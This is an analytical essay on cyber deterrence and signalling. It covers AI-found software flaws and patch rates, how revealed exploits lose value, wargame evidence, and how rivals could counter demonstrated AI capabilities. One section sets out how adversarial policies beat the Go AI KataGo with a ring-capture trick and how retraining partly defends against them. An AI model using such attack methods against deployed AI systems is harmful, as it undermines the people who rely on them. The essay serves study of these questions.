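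How many secret exploits AI will uncover depends on how common flaws are. Ablon and Bogart offered two explanations for the small overlap between what BUSBY held and what the public found. There may be so many flaws that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case AI can find thousands and still miss most of an agency's stock. Or flaws may be so hard to find that few searchers find any. If they are also scarce, a much better searcher could find nearly all of the stock. Mozilla's experience suggests that flaws are more plentiful than people supposed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker model. Firefox was already among the world's more carefully examined programs. But the result doesn't show how many flaws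 remain, and a few more such rounds could exhaust them.

Intelligence agencies can also use AI to replace the exploits they lose. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw they had found into a working exploit, and AI models can now do some of that work in hours. An agency might then lose and replace exploits faster without having fewer of them. It would lose the most exploits in popular software and the fewest in old industrial equipment that nobody is scanning or will ever patch.

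In *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), VulnCheck could confirm attacks using only 14 of 1,061 published flaws that AI had helped to find. That is 1.3 percent, about the same share as for flaws in general. The share would probably be higher if AI were regularly exposing attackers' secret exploits. This is weak evidence about states, however, because VulnCheck can't count well-hidden exploits.

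### Finding flaws is quicker than fixing them

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. On 22 May 2026 it had 23,019 candidate flaws. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company as saying it had disclosed 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers, who had patched 97. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had 37,966 candidates, of which it had disclosed 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629.

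| Date in 2026 | Candidates found | Disclosed to maintainers | Patched | Patched, as share of disclosed | Patched, as share of all found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12.4% | 1.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the May total covers Mythos Preview's findings and the November total covers every Claude model's. The two percentages in each row also measure different things. Only 1.7 percent of all findings have led to a patch, mostly because Anthropic and the six security firms it has hired can't check and report flaws as fast as the models find them. Maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has told them about, so the share of disclosed flaws they have patched, 12.4 percent, is a better measure of how quickly they work, although recently reported flaws lower it.

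To allow for the recent reports, we can assume that all 629 patches went to flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by 22 May. Maintainers would then have patched only 39 percent of those flaws more than five months after that date. The true share must be lower, unless many maintainers fixed flaws without telling anyone, which Anthropic says happens. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slow cases. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

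In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reviewed the public ledger for VulnCheck in September and found 202 findings listed as fixed, or 0.8 percent of the 26,153 that Anthropic then claimed, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and expects more as unreported findings age. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Many of the findings are therefore probably not flaws that an intelligence agency would bother to keep.

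The figures are fairly reassuring for a state with a hidden stock of exploits. In November Anthropic had nearly 33,000 candidate flaws that it had not reported to anyone who could fix them. The outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the candidates they reviewed, though they gave priority to those that looked most serious, so the rate for the rest may be lower. An exploit that uses one of these unreported flaws works as well as it ever did, even though an AI company knows about the flaw. Even a flaw that Anthropic counts as patched may still be open on most machines, because Anthropic counts fixes that have been released, whether or not they have been installed.

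Companies that own their code can patch much faster than volunteers. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, a product Anthropic sells to businesses, a Claude model had worked on over 2,100 patches. AI may therefore help rich, well-organised targets more than others, which would widen the gap that Healey described.

### How soon attacks follow disclosure

A patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take experts weeks. WannaCry, for instance, struck 59 days after Microsoft issued the patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit from a Firefox patch in just under an hour. For the patches studied, the median time between a fix becoming visible in Firefox's public code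 and the release of the repaired browser was 19 days. Anthropic was testing its own model, on one part of the browser, and an attacker would still have to find targets and get past other defences.

If AI had already given attackers a large advantage, they should be exploiting more flaws soon after disclosure. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws for which evidence of an attack first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. But attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of newly published flaws had risen by 45 percent in six months. The share exploited on or before the day of publication was 24 percent in 2024, 29 percent in 2025 and 23 percent in the first half of 2026, so there is no clear trend.

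The old flaws in VulnCheck's count matter more for r. Attackers first exploited about 30 percent of the 495 flaws more than a year after publication, and 11 percent of them more than four years after. They must have expected to find machines that still had those flaws.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), by contrast, estimates the mean time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days, meaning that on average attackers started a week before the patch came out. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the equivalent figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024. The two companies count from different events, and a few flaws that attackers had used secretly for months could pull an average below zero while leaving a median well above it. Google's figure reflects the use of exploits while they are still secret, so it doesn't show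 how long one works after its owner reveals it.

### Rough values for r

The clocks can be combined in a simple way. Let c be the share of targets that stop the exploit without a patch, and let f be the share that have installed a patch. If the two are independent,

r = (1 − c)(1 − f).

Until someone has written a patch, f is zero and r depends only on c. Suppose a state reveals an exploit for a popular program, a patch takes two weeks, and one owner in ten finds some other protection. After a week, r is 0.9. If three-quarters of owners have installed the patch after a year, r is 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23.

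For a single organisation, c and f are chances instead of shares. A ministry that has just seen a demonstration might have a 60 percent chance of blocking the exploit within a week by means other than the patch, so r is 0.4. After a year it will almost certainly have installed the patch, and if f is 0.95, r is 0.02.

The ranges in this table are judgments informed by the evidence above. They assume that the target notices the demonstration and can work out which flaw it exploited, or learn this from the maker.

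| Target | r after a week | r after a year |
|---|---|---|
| One well-run organisation | 0.2–0.6 | below 0.05 |
| A whole economy | 0.7–0.95 | 0.05–0.3 |

The value for an economy after a year has the firmest basis, since the Log4j downloads fall near the top of the range. Software that updates itself, like Firefox, belongs near the bottom of the range or below it. The value for a single organisation after a week is the least certain. If the organisation can safely unplug the system, r could be close to zero within hours. Otherwise, r depends a good deal on how soon a patch exists. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommended installing the most urgent patches within three days. But Microsoft's Autopatch service, which Xiao and colleagues think is on the faster side, typically takes seven days to send a patch to 90 percent of the devices in a fleet and forces them to restart only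 on day 11.

AI will probably lower r first for well-run organisations, by helping their engineers find the cause and write a fix. It helps less when a hospital can update its scanners only at fixed times or a factory is waiting on its supplier, and the extra patches AI produces add work for the people who install them. The value of r for an economy after a year may therefore fall slowly. But the machines still vulnerable by then will tend to be the neglected ones, so the damage an attacker could do will usually have shrunk by more than r indicates.

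If a target thinks a sender is only 20 percent likely to have a working weapon, demonstrating one would strengthen the sender's threat for the first week, whatever the target is in almost all cases. A year later, the demonstration would have weakened the threat to a well-run ministry and made little difference to the threat to an economy. If the sender's strong reputation already makes the target think it is 80 percent likely to have such a weapon, a demonstration would strengthen the threat only against an economy, and only for the first few weeks.

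## Can states signal with cyber weapons all the same?

A state can't threaten a well-run ministry for long with an exploit it has already revealed. It might still frighten the ministry with other exploits it has kept secret, if it can persuade the ministry that they exist. Strategists have suggested that a state could do this by revealing one exploit to advertise the others, boasting in general terms, attacking openly, or leaving an intrusion for the rival to find.

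### Giving one exploit away

Neuman and Poznansky propose that a state should deliberately "burn" an exploit by revealing it to a rival without attacking. The state would privately send the rival's leaders a demand and a description of a flaw in their systems that they didn't know about, perhaps with directions to the faulty code. In the pumping station example, the official would leave his laptop at home and hand the minister a page describing the flaw in Halden's program. The ministry could then fix the flaw, but it would have to worry about what else the official's government had.

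According to Neuman and Poznansky, revealing an exploit to a rival sends a signal in three ways. First, it gives the rival an idea of the sender's remaining arsenal, which the rival can be "reasonably sure" is at least as damaging as the exploit it has seen. Second, it shows resolve, because the sender has given up something that took time and skill to make. Third, the choice of exploit indicates how much the sender cares about the dispute. Revealing a way to block a database is a milder message than revealing a way to cut off a region's power and water.

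The first claim is true if the sender has several exploits and burns the least useful one. But a government with only one exploit could burn it and hope the rival assumes it has a stockpile. The first claim also conflicts with the third. If the sender burns a powerful exploit to show how much it cares, the rival has no reason to think the others are as powerful. Neuman and Poznansky themselves think states are unlikely to have many of the most damaging zero-days.

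Whether a poorly stocked state would bluff in this way depends on what the exploit is worth to it. Suppose that n exploits are together worth √n. (The formula is only illustrative.) Each extra exploit then adds less than the one before, as it would if the later ones were mostly spares. A state that burns one of its n exploits loses

√n − √(n − 1).

A state with 20 exploits loses about 0.11 (4.47 − 4.36) by burning one. A state with 2 loses about 0.41 (1.41 − 1). If the rival would respond with a concession worth 0.25, the first state would gain 0.14 overall and the second would lose 0.16. Only the well-stocked state would therefore burn an exploit, so the rival can infer from a burned exploit that the state has many more.

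However, the rival can conclude only that the sender started with at least 5 exploits, not that it has 20. A state with 5 would lose 0.24 by burning one and would still find the concession worthwhile, while a state with 4 would lose 0.27 and would not. If the concession were worth 0.5, even the state with 2 would burn one, and the rival would learn less still. The rival might then demand a bigger sacrifice before conceding, such as burning three exploits at once. The state with 20 would lose about 0.35 by doing this, and the state with 2 couldn't do it.

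If every exploit were worth the same, say 0.2, both states would burn one for a concession of 0.25, so the rival couldn't tell them apart. Equal value is a reasonable assumption when each exploit opens a different system, because no exploit is then a spare for another. A state can also bluff with little loss by burning an exploit it expects to lose soon anyway. If AI is shortening the lives of secret exploits in popular software, more states will have such exploits to burn.

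The example also weakens the claim about resolve. A well-stocked state loses little by burning an exploit, which makes doing so good evidence of a large arsenal but poor evidence that the state cares about the dispute. The state with 20 exploits has shown only that it values the concession at more than 0.11. The state with 2 would show much more resolve by burning one, but it would have only one left to threaten with.

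Neuman and Poznansky also discuss the risk that revealing one flaw will ruin operations the sender meant to keep, since several weapons may rely on the same way into a system. They think this may matter less than it seems, and quote Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, who says cyber weapons are very often handcrafted for a specific target. But if so, revealing a flaw in the waterworks is weak evidence that the sender can also stop the trains. Libicki makes the same point more generally. A state with a missile can use it against anyone within range, but a state that can attack one computer system may be unable to attack another, and may not know until it tries to get in.

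The rival may also misread the message, because telling another government about a flaw without making any demand can be a gesture of goodwill, as Neuman and Poznansky point out. They also see a benefit in secrecy. The rival's leaders can give way without public humiliation, and no citizens have suffered an attack that their government must avenge. They don't expect large concessions. The United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout, but a cyber threat might influence a smaller matter, as economic sanctions do.

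### Claims of strength without detail

A government can also say that it is powerful without giving details. James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in 2011 that the United States should talk more about its offensive cyber abilities, because a weapon nobody knows about doesn't scare anybody. Libicki quotes President Obama telling business leaders in 2015 that China and Russia were close but "we're still the best at this." Obama added that many countries would have significant problems if the United States went on the offensive. After meeting Vladimir Putin in Geneva in June 2021, President Biden told reporters that Putin knew the United States had significant cyber capability, though not exactly what it was. Biden had also given Putin a list of sixteen kinds of infrastructure that Russia should leave alone.

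Remarks like these avoid the use-and-lose problem because no engineer can write a patch from them. But they can't do much to change anyone's mind. In the earlier calculation, q was the target's belief that the sender has a working weapon. When Obama and Biden spoke, q was already high for the United States because of Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks. A government with a q of 0.2 would gain more from being believed, but its rivals know it could say the same words without having any exploits.

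A state could instead spend money visibly. The political scientist Nadiya Kostyuk distinguishes a state's public cyber capacity, such as an openly announced military cyber command, from the private capacity it conceals. Setting up a command doesn't reveal the flaws that the state's cyber weapons exploit, and a bluffing state would still have to pay for the staff and the building, so a command is a better signal than a speech. But it doesn't show that the staff have found a way into a particular target, such as another country's waterworks.

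In January 2026, after US forces had seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, President Trump said that the city's lights had largely gone out because of a certain expertise that the United States had. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, listed Cyber Command among the organisations that had helped to clear a path for the aircraft. Neither man explained the method. Other governments could see that the operation had worked, which is better evidence than a boast, but they couldn't tell from these statements how much hacking had contributed.

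Even if they gave hacking most of the credit, the effect on deterrence might be small. Libicki describes an aggressor who isn't worried about American air raids because it trusts its air defences, until its own cyber specialists warn that the Americans could switch those defences off. The cyber capability adds to deterrence here only by making the air raid more likely to succeed, and Libicki thinks this is too indirect to weigh heavily with the aggressor.

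### Attacks meant to be traced

A "loud" cyber weapon is one that the victim can easily discover and trace to its owner. The head of US Cyber Command had said the command was looking for such weapons, and *Overcoming the Cyber Weapons Paradox* (Goines, 2017) explains why. American cyber operations normally conceal what happened and who did it, so they don't warn anyone. With a loud weapon, the United States could show which assets it would defend, what it could do, and that it was willing to act. Because an open attack invites retaliation, it is better evidence of resolve than revealing an exploit and losing the use of it.

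It also comes later. As Goines points out, a state that has to impose the cost it threatened has already failed to deter the act it is punishing. Any benefit comes from the victim or some onlooker behaving differently next time. By then the victim has probably repaired the flaw, so a loud weapon has the same drawback as a burned exploit. An onlooker will change its behavior only if it believes the state still has other weapons.

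Goines is most concerned about a second loss, to the attacker's own spying. Military units and intelligence agencies may be using the same flaw, and a conspicuous attack could end years of undetected access. The approval process is classified, but he infers from unclassified documents that it is improvised for each operation. A single senior authority has to approve an attack, probably without a shared record of the flaws that other agencies are using. The target may also find and patch the flaw during the reviews. Goines recommends a working group of the agencies involved, which would decide in advance which weapons to use and which to keep.

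That would prevent some wasteful losses, but it can't make a revealed exploit work again. It might also make the signal less convincing. If the group always chose exploits that no agency wanted, a rival that realised this would learn as little as it does when a state reveals exploits it is about to lose.

When Libicki wrote in 2018, the United States had never openly retaliated with a cyberattack, and it had not taken credit for Stuxnet. Other countries were less reticent. China used a tool known as the Great Cannon to attack GitHub, a software-sharing website that had given people in China a way to read *The New York Times*. Iran almost certainly retaliated for Stuxnet by attacking American banks. Both were denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. Such attacks don't need a secret flaw, so the attacker can repeat them.

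Such attacks are an exception to the use-and-lose argument, but a minor one, because the website usually recovers once the traffic stops. According to Libicki, the United States has renounced them anyway.

### Access that a rival is allowed to find

In June 2019 *The New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code inside Russia's power grid, partly as a warning and partly to prepare for a conflict. It said National Security Council officials had raised no security objection to publishing the story, which suggested that the Americans may have wanted Russia to notice. President Trump said the story was untrue. If the officials did want to send a message, the story let them do so without telling Russian engineers which machines to examine.

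Planted access is in some ways a better threat than an unused exploit, because the sender has already done the difficult work of getting in. The Russians would need to search a very large system, and they couldn't be certain afterwards that they had found everything. But a newspaper story doesn't prove that the code is there. If it wasn't, the story may still have led Russia to search for it, and the United States lost very little.

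In February 2024 American agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers they say works for the Chinese state, had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had stayed in some of them for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt those services in a major crisis or war. China denied involvement. The group probably didn't intend to be discovered, because it had worked hard to stay hidden, largely by using the same tools as the networks' own administrators.

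China may have used the discovery afterwards. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks about the intrusions at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning about Taiwan. If that reading is right, China was threatening to use access that the Americans already knew about, so it revealed little that was still secret. The threat depended on how much of that access the Americans had not removed. Since the group used ordinary administrators' tools, no single patch would have removed it all.

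Neither case is clear evidence that this kind of signal works. Outsiders can't be sure that the access existed in the Russian case, or that anyone meant to send a message in the Chinese case. Nobody knows what Russia or the United States would have done otherwise.

### Evidence from wargames

In a wargame, researchers can give some players an exploit, withhold it from others, and compare what they do. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that did this between 2018 and 2020 with 580 players, including naval officers, students, technologists and nuclear specialists. They formed 115 teams, usually of four to six people, and each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first of two crises, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a border region. In the second,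 it invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Teams in the second learned from intelligence reports that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. Teams in the third had the exploit and received the reports, and teams in the fourth had neither.

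| Team's situation | Used its exploit in the first crisis | Used its exploit in the second crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit, and vulnerable to one | roughly half that rate | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerable only | had none | had none | 0% |
| Neither | had none | had none | 0% |

The neighbour's exploit was a credible cyber threat to the team. In the first crisis it seems to have deterred some cyberattacks, since vulnerable teams used their own exploit about half as often as teams that weren't vulnerable. Schneider and colleagues detected no deterrent effect in the second crisis. Some vulnerable teams attacked because they were vulnerable, hoping to disable the neighbour's weapons before the neighbour disabled theirs.

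The vulnerable teams' countermeasures are more relevant to the use-and-lose argument, because a threat is weaker if the target thinks it can fix the flaw. The researchers told these teams that it was unclear how to fix the problem, but many still planned to patch it or to show that their command system was resilient.

Other teams gave junior commanders the authority to launch, or automated the decision, so that cutting off the leaders would no longer prevent a nuclear strike. Neither measure involved the flaw itself. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked the command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about the order. A state that threatened a rival with such an exploit might therefore lose the use of it and also make the rival more likely to start a nuclear war by accident.

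Having an exploit mainly made teams bolder. Nineteen teams planned to combine a cyberattack on the neighbour's nuclear command with other kinds of attack on its nuclear forces. One team with an exploit planned to use it, then announce the attack and give the neighbour three hours to withdraw. This is the brief opportunity for extortion that Gartzke and Lindsay describe. Over 30 percent of the teams without such an exploit still included one in their plans for the second crisis. The figures for nuclear use are less reliable because they represent only about five teams in one group and three in the other.

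The game had no live opponent, and each crisis consisted of one move, so nobody could respond to a demonstration. Schneider and colleagues had also made the exploit more effective than a real one was likely to be, so that if it changed nothing, they could conclude that a weaker one wouldn't either.

Tantalus, the game Booth and Reddie later reported on, did have live opponents. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, built it to study the conflict between communicating a cyber threat and preserving the weapon. Letchford, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing House Advisory Committee Meeting*, describe two ways a threat can backfire. The target may defend itself against the weapon ("muting") or acquire a similar one ("mirroring"). They planned to compare vague threats, such as promising to respond with "my cyber capabilities", with specific ones, such as promising to attack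 the target's economy with ransomware. If players made fewer specific threats, that would suggest they worried about revealing too much.

Wars in which states openly used cyber capabilities have been rare, as *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) points out, so history offers little material for such a comparison. Booth and Reddie's 2026 article doesn't give the result of the comparison or the size of the gap they found between cyber and nuclear threats.

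Some of that gap may have come from the rules. Kelvin, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) explain in *Contextualizing and Characterizing Cyber Deterrence* that the three kinds of attack in Tantalus (cyber, nuclear and conventional) differed in damage, in how variable their effects were, and in how likely they were to hurt the attacker. Players who were more afraid of nuclear threats may simply have been responding to those differences. Players also had to use resources to make a threat, and they received a benefit if they carried it out against someone who had ignored it. Real governments don't get that benefit, so threats of every kind may have been more believable in the game than outside it. Sandia Lab News (2024) reports that the laboratory released the game to the public, so players didn't need any experience of government.

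### Why a believed threat may still be weak

In *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence*, Libicki argues that cyber reprisals would deter weakly even if nobody doubted that the United States could carry them out. One difficulty is matching them to an offence. A reprisal has to hurt enough to outweigh what the aggressor gains, but if it is far out of proportion to the offence, the aggressor won't expect the United States to risk the fight that might follow. Cyberattacks do mostly financial damage, which would hardly matter to a country already facing invasion or an air campaign like NATO's against Serbia in 1999. The damage might be noticeable alongside a single cruise missile strike, like the one on Sudan in 1998. The United States has also endorsed a United Nations agreement not to attack critical infrastructure in peacetime, which rules out many of the targets that a rival would most want to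 protect.

Advertising the cyber option may even weaken deterrence, because a rival may conclude that the United States would choose it over something worse. Suppose a rival sees a one-in-four chance of a missile strike that would cost it 60 units, so it expects to lose 15. The United States then boasts about its hackers. The rival now sees a three-in-ten chance of a cyberattack costing 20 and only a one-in-ten chance of the missile strike. It thinks retaliation of some kind is more likely than before, but its expected loss has fallen to 12. (These figures are invented too.)

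A further problem is that neither side knows exactly how much damage a cyberattack would do or how long the victim would need to recover. In theory this uncertainty could make the threat more frightening, but Libicki expects the opposite, because the leaders who need deterring are inclined to take risks and tend to be optimists. An air raid that would certainly do 50 units of damage has the same average effect as a cyberattack that has an even chance of doing 100 and otherwise fails. But a leader who persuades himself that the cyberattack has only a one-in-four chance of working expects just 25 units of damage from it, and he can't dismiss the threat of the air raid so easily. He may also reason that the Americans, who are just as uncertain, will hesitate to use a weapon that could do far too much or nothing at all.

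Finally, the target can limit the damage by paying for better security. Libicki argues that in the long run a cyber threat can't be worse than the cost of reducing the risk to a tolerable level. If a country could protect its waterworks for 30 units, a threat to do 100 units of damage to them amounts to a threat to make it spend 30. The limit doesn't apply in a crisis that ends before the security improvements are finished, and Libicki admits that governments often can't make private owners spend the money. But a country that hasn't bothered to protect itself may not be very frightened by the threat.

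Libicki concludes that the United States should probably brandish cyberattacks only against cyber aggression, where a reprisal in kind is easier to keep proportionate. But Booth and Reddie found that players in Tantalus seldom made threats of any kind when they faced a possible cyberattack. They made far more when they faced a physical attack, although threats would have worked about equally well in both cases.

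## Can a rival disable an AI capability once it has seen it?

What a rival can do about an AI capability depends on what exactly it has seen.

The invented story continues some years later, when the official with the laptop returns to the neighbouring ministry to show what his government's AI models can do. He again opens a valve at a pumping station, this time with an exploit that a model wrote. He then asks the minister to name any other program the ministry uses, and comes back the next morning with a newly found flaw in it. He hands over a chart of where the neighbour's submarines were last Tuesday, which a second model worked out from faint traces in ocean sensor data. Finally, he invites the neighbour's best pilots to fly against a drone controlled by a third model, and the drone beats them all.

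| What he showed | Kind of capability | What the neighbour can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The open valve | A product of an AI system | Patch the flaw or disconnect the stations |
| A new flaw overnight | A general ability | Remove flaws from its software before the model finds them |
| The chart | An ability that needs an unaware opponent | Move or hide the submarines differently |
| The drone | A trained system with weak points | Practise against it until someone finds a manoeuvre it handles badly |

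The valve example is an ordinary case of a revealed exploit. Engineers patch a flaw the same way whether an analyst or a model found it, so the earlier estimates of r, the chance that a revealed exploit still works, apply here too. A rival can counter a single plan just as easily once it has seen it. If the official had shown the minister an invasion plan, the neighbour would have moved its troops.

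The ability to find flaws is much harder to disable, because it is in the model's weights and the computers that run it, out of the ministry's reach. The neighbour could try to destroy the data centres. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, ask how escalatory such an attack would be and whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets in wartime, but they leave both questions open.

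Similarly, a rival that defeated one weapon produced by AI research would leave the research process intact. Generous and colleagues compare half a dozen mathematicians, who might spend a year and a million dollars on one long-shot idea for breaking a code, with AI agents that could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Those figures are for attempts, though, and all thousand could fail. The comparison is most convincing for problems whose answers are easy to check, since a machine can then discard the failures itself. Finding software flaws is often such a problem, because running an exploit shows whether it works.

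### Capabilities that depend on surprise

The chart of submarines raises a question that strategists studied before AI was involved, namely when a state should reveal a clandestine military capability (one that works partly because the opponent doesn't know about it). In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long answer that it depends on how easily the opponent could counter the capability and how unique it is, meaning whether the state has another way to do the same job. A state risks least by revealing a capability that is hard to counter and that it could replace, and it should hide one that is easy to counter and has no substitute.

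By this criterion, the kind of trace the model relies on matters more than the fact that AI found it. If the model detects the hum of one pump, the neighbour's navy can mount the pump on rubber. If it detects the disturbance that any large hull makes in the water, the navy may need new submarines. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. They present these delays as a danger to the United States, which might be unable to repair its deterrent in time. For a state deciding whether to reveal a capability, such delays in a rival's response are an advantage, since the capability could keep working for years after the rival learned of it.

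The navy wouldn't have to wait for new submarines, however. It could change their routes, send out decoys or keep more of them at sea. The chart would help it choose, because its officers know where every submarine really was. If the chart shows seven of their ten, they can compare the three it missed with the rest and learn what defeats the model. The official could conceal this by marking only two submarines, but the navy might then suspect that a spy had told him about them. The use-and-lose problem therefore returns in a milder form, since the navy would learn the most from the evidence that would best convince it.

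Deception can be even easier to disable once a rival has seen it. Suppose a model can imitate a general's voice well enough to order a unit to stand down. Once the unit's commander knows this, he can insist on calling the general back, which takes a minute. But a whole population can't adopt this habit as easily, so the same technique may still work on pensioners for years.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe made a broader version of this argument in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They asked whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than those who would guard against misuse. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can write one fix and send it to every customer. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same is true of their own work, because some harmful uses of AI exploit the way people and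 institutions behave, which nobody can fix by sending out a patch.

This is bad for public safety, but it means a state may lose less by revealing an AI capability than by revealing an exploit. The argument applies only partly to demonstrations, because published research explains how to build something, while a demonstration may show only that it exists. The argument also hardly applies to AI hacking, because software makers can issue fixes. A state that revealed an AI capability for persuasion could probably use it for longer than a state that revealed one for breaking into computers.

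### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

The drone is different because the neighbour can look for faults in the AI system itself. The best evidence on how this might turn out comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a free Go program that plays far better than any human. It combines a trained network, which evaluates a position without looking ahead, with a search that examines up to thousands of possible continuations before each move.

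In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker program solely to beat the Go AI KataGo. At first, the attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, and training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

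When researchers trained an attacker against the repaired version of KataGo, it found a more serious weakness. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 percent of games when KataGo searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players, and 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo had over an hour for each move. Yet the attacker is generally bad at Go and loses to amateurs.

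In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding positions with such rings to its training, at first in 0.08 percent of its practice games. This defeated the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though that version searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new KataGo. It won 47 percent of games with KataGo searching at a superhuman level, still using rings but in a slightly different way.

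In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether more extensive defences would work better. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. They also put one version through nine rounds of training, alternately improving the attacker and the defender. Finally, they built a new Go program using a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to test whether the weakness came from KataGo's older design, which may judge a group of stones too locally. The table shows the attackers' results against all these programs. "Search" is the approximate number of positions the defending program examined before each move.

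| Defending program | Attacker | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | original | 32 | 0% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
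| KataGo after nine rounds | last of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer program | retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 27 percent comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.) Every defence lost to an attacker that had trained against it. Another attacker beat the December 2023 version in 91 percent of games at low search with a trick that didn't involve rings. The trick led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a way that later revived a dead group of the attacker's stones.

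The defences helped. After the nine rounds, KataGo was vulnerable to a newly trained attacker only when KataGo searched little, and 42 percent is much less than 97. But the remaining weakness is a poor result for a program this strong. A human beginner can learn to avoid the ring trick from a short explanation, while KataGo remained vulnerable after training on a great many examples.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ResTNet*, got a result that looks better by mixing transformer layers into an older type of network. The original attacker's success rate fell from 70 percent to 24 percent over 720 games, all starting from 24 prepared openings that already contained a ring. But they didn't train a new attacker against the improved network, and earlier defences had also learned to beat an old attacker. KataGo has since released transformer networks. According to *Transformers are here*, a notice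 from AI Sensei, a company that sells analysis of Go games, these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That is a gain in ordinary playing strength, and KataGo was already very strong in that sense when it was losing to the ring trick.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker, but they also found that defending against any one unchanging attack takes little computing. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The side that moves last therefore has the advantage. If the neighbour uses a manoeuvre that defeats the drone in a border skirmish, the owner can retrain the drone within weeks, and the neighbour will have to search for a new one. The manoeuvre is itself a use-and-lose capability, so the neighbour has good reason to save it for a war.

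The drone's owner may then badly overestimate its own strength. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, many enthusiasts and professionals used it for years without discovering the ring trick. A long record of victories shows that a system is good against ordinary opponents, but it is weak evidence that the system can beat an opponent that has trained specifically to defeat it.

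### What an opponent needs in order to find the weak point

Neither group of researchers used KataGo's weights to find these weaknesses. The attacking program could submit any position to KataGo's network and see its response, but not its internal workings. This was easy to arrange because anyone can download KataGo. The attack also took a good deal of computing. Training the original ring attacker took about 14 percent as much computing as training KataGo, and the attacker that beat the repaired version took roughly 50 percent more than the original attacker.

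An opponent that had only watched KataGo win a few games could not have done this, and the neighbour's pilots are in much the same position. A display against ten pilots shows that the drone is good without giving the neighbour thousands of practice flights. A state that wants to show off a trained system can therefore reduce the risk by limiting how often others can test it, especially in situations they choose. This doesn't work for an exploit, because a single use can give it away.

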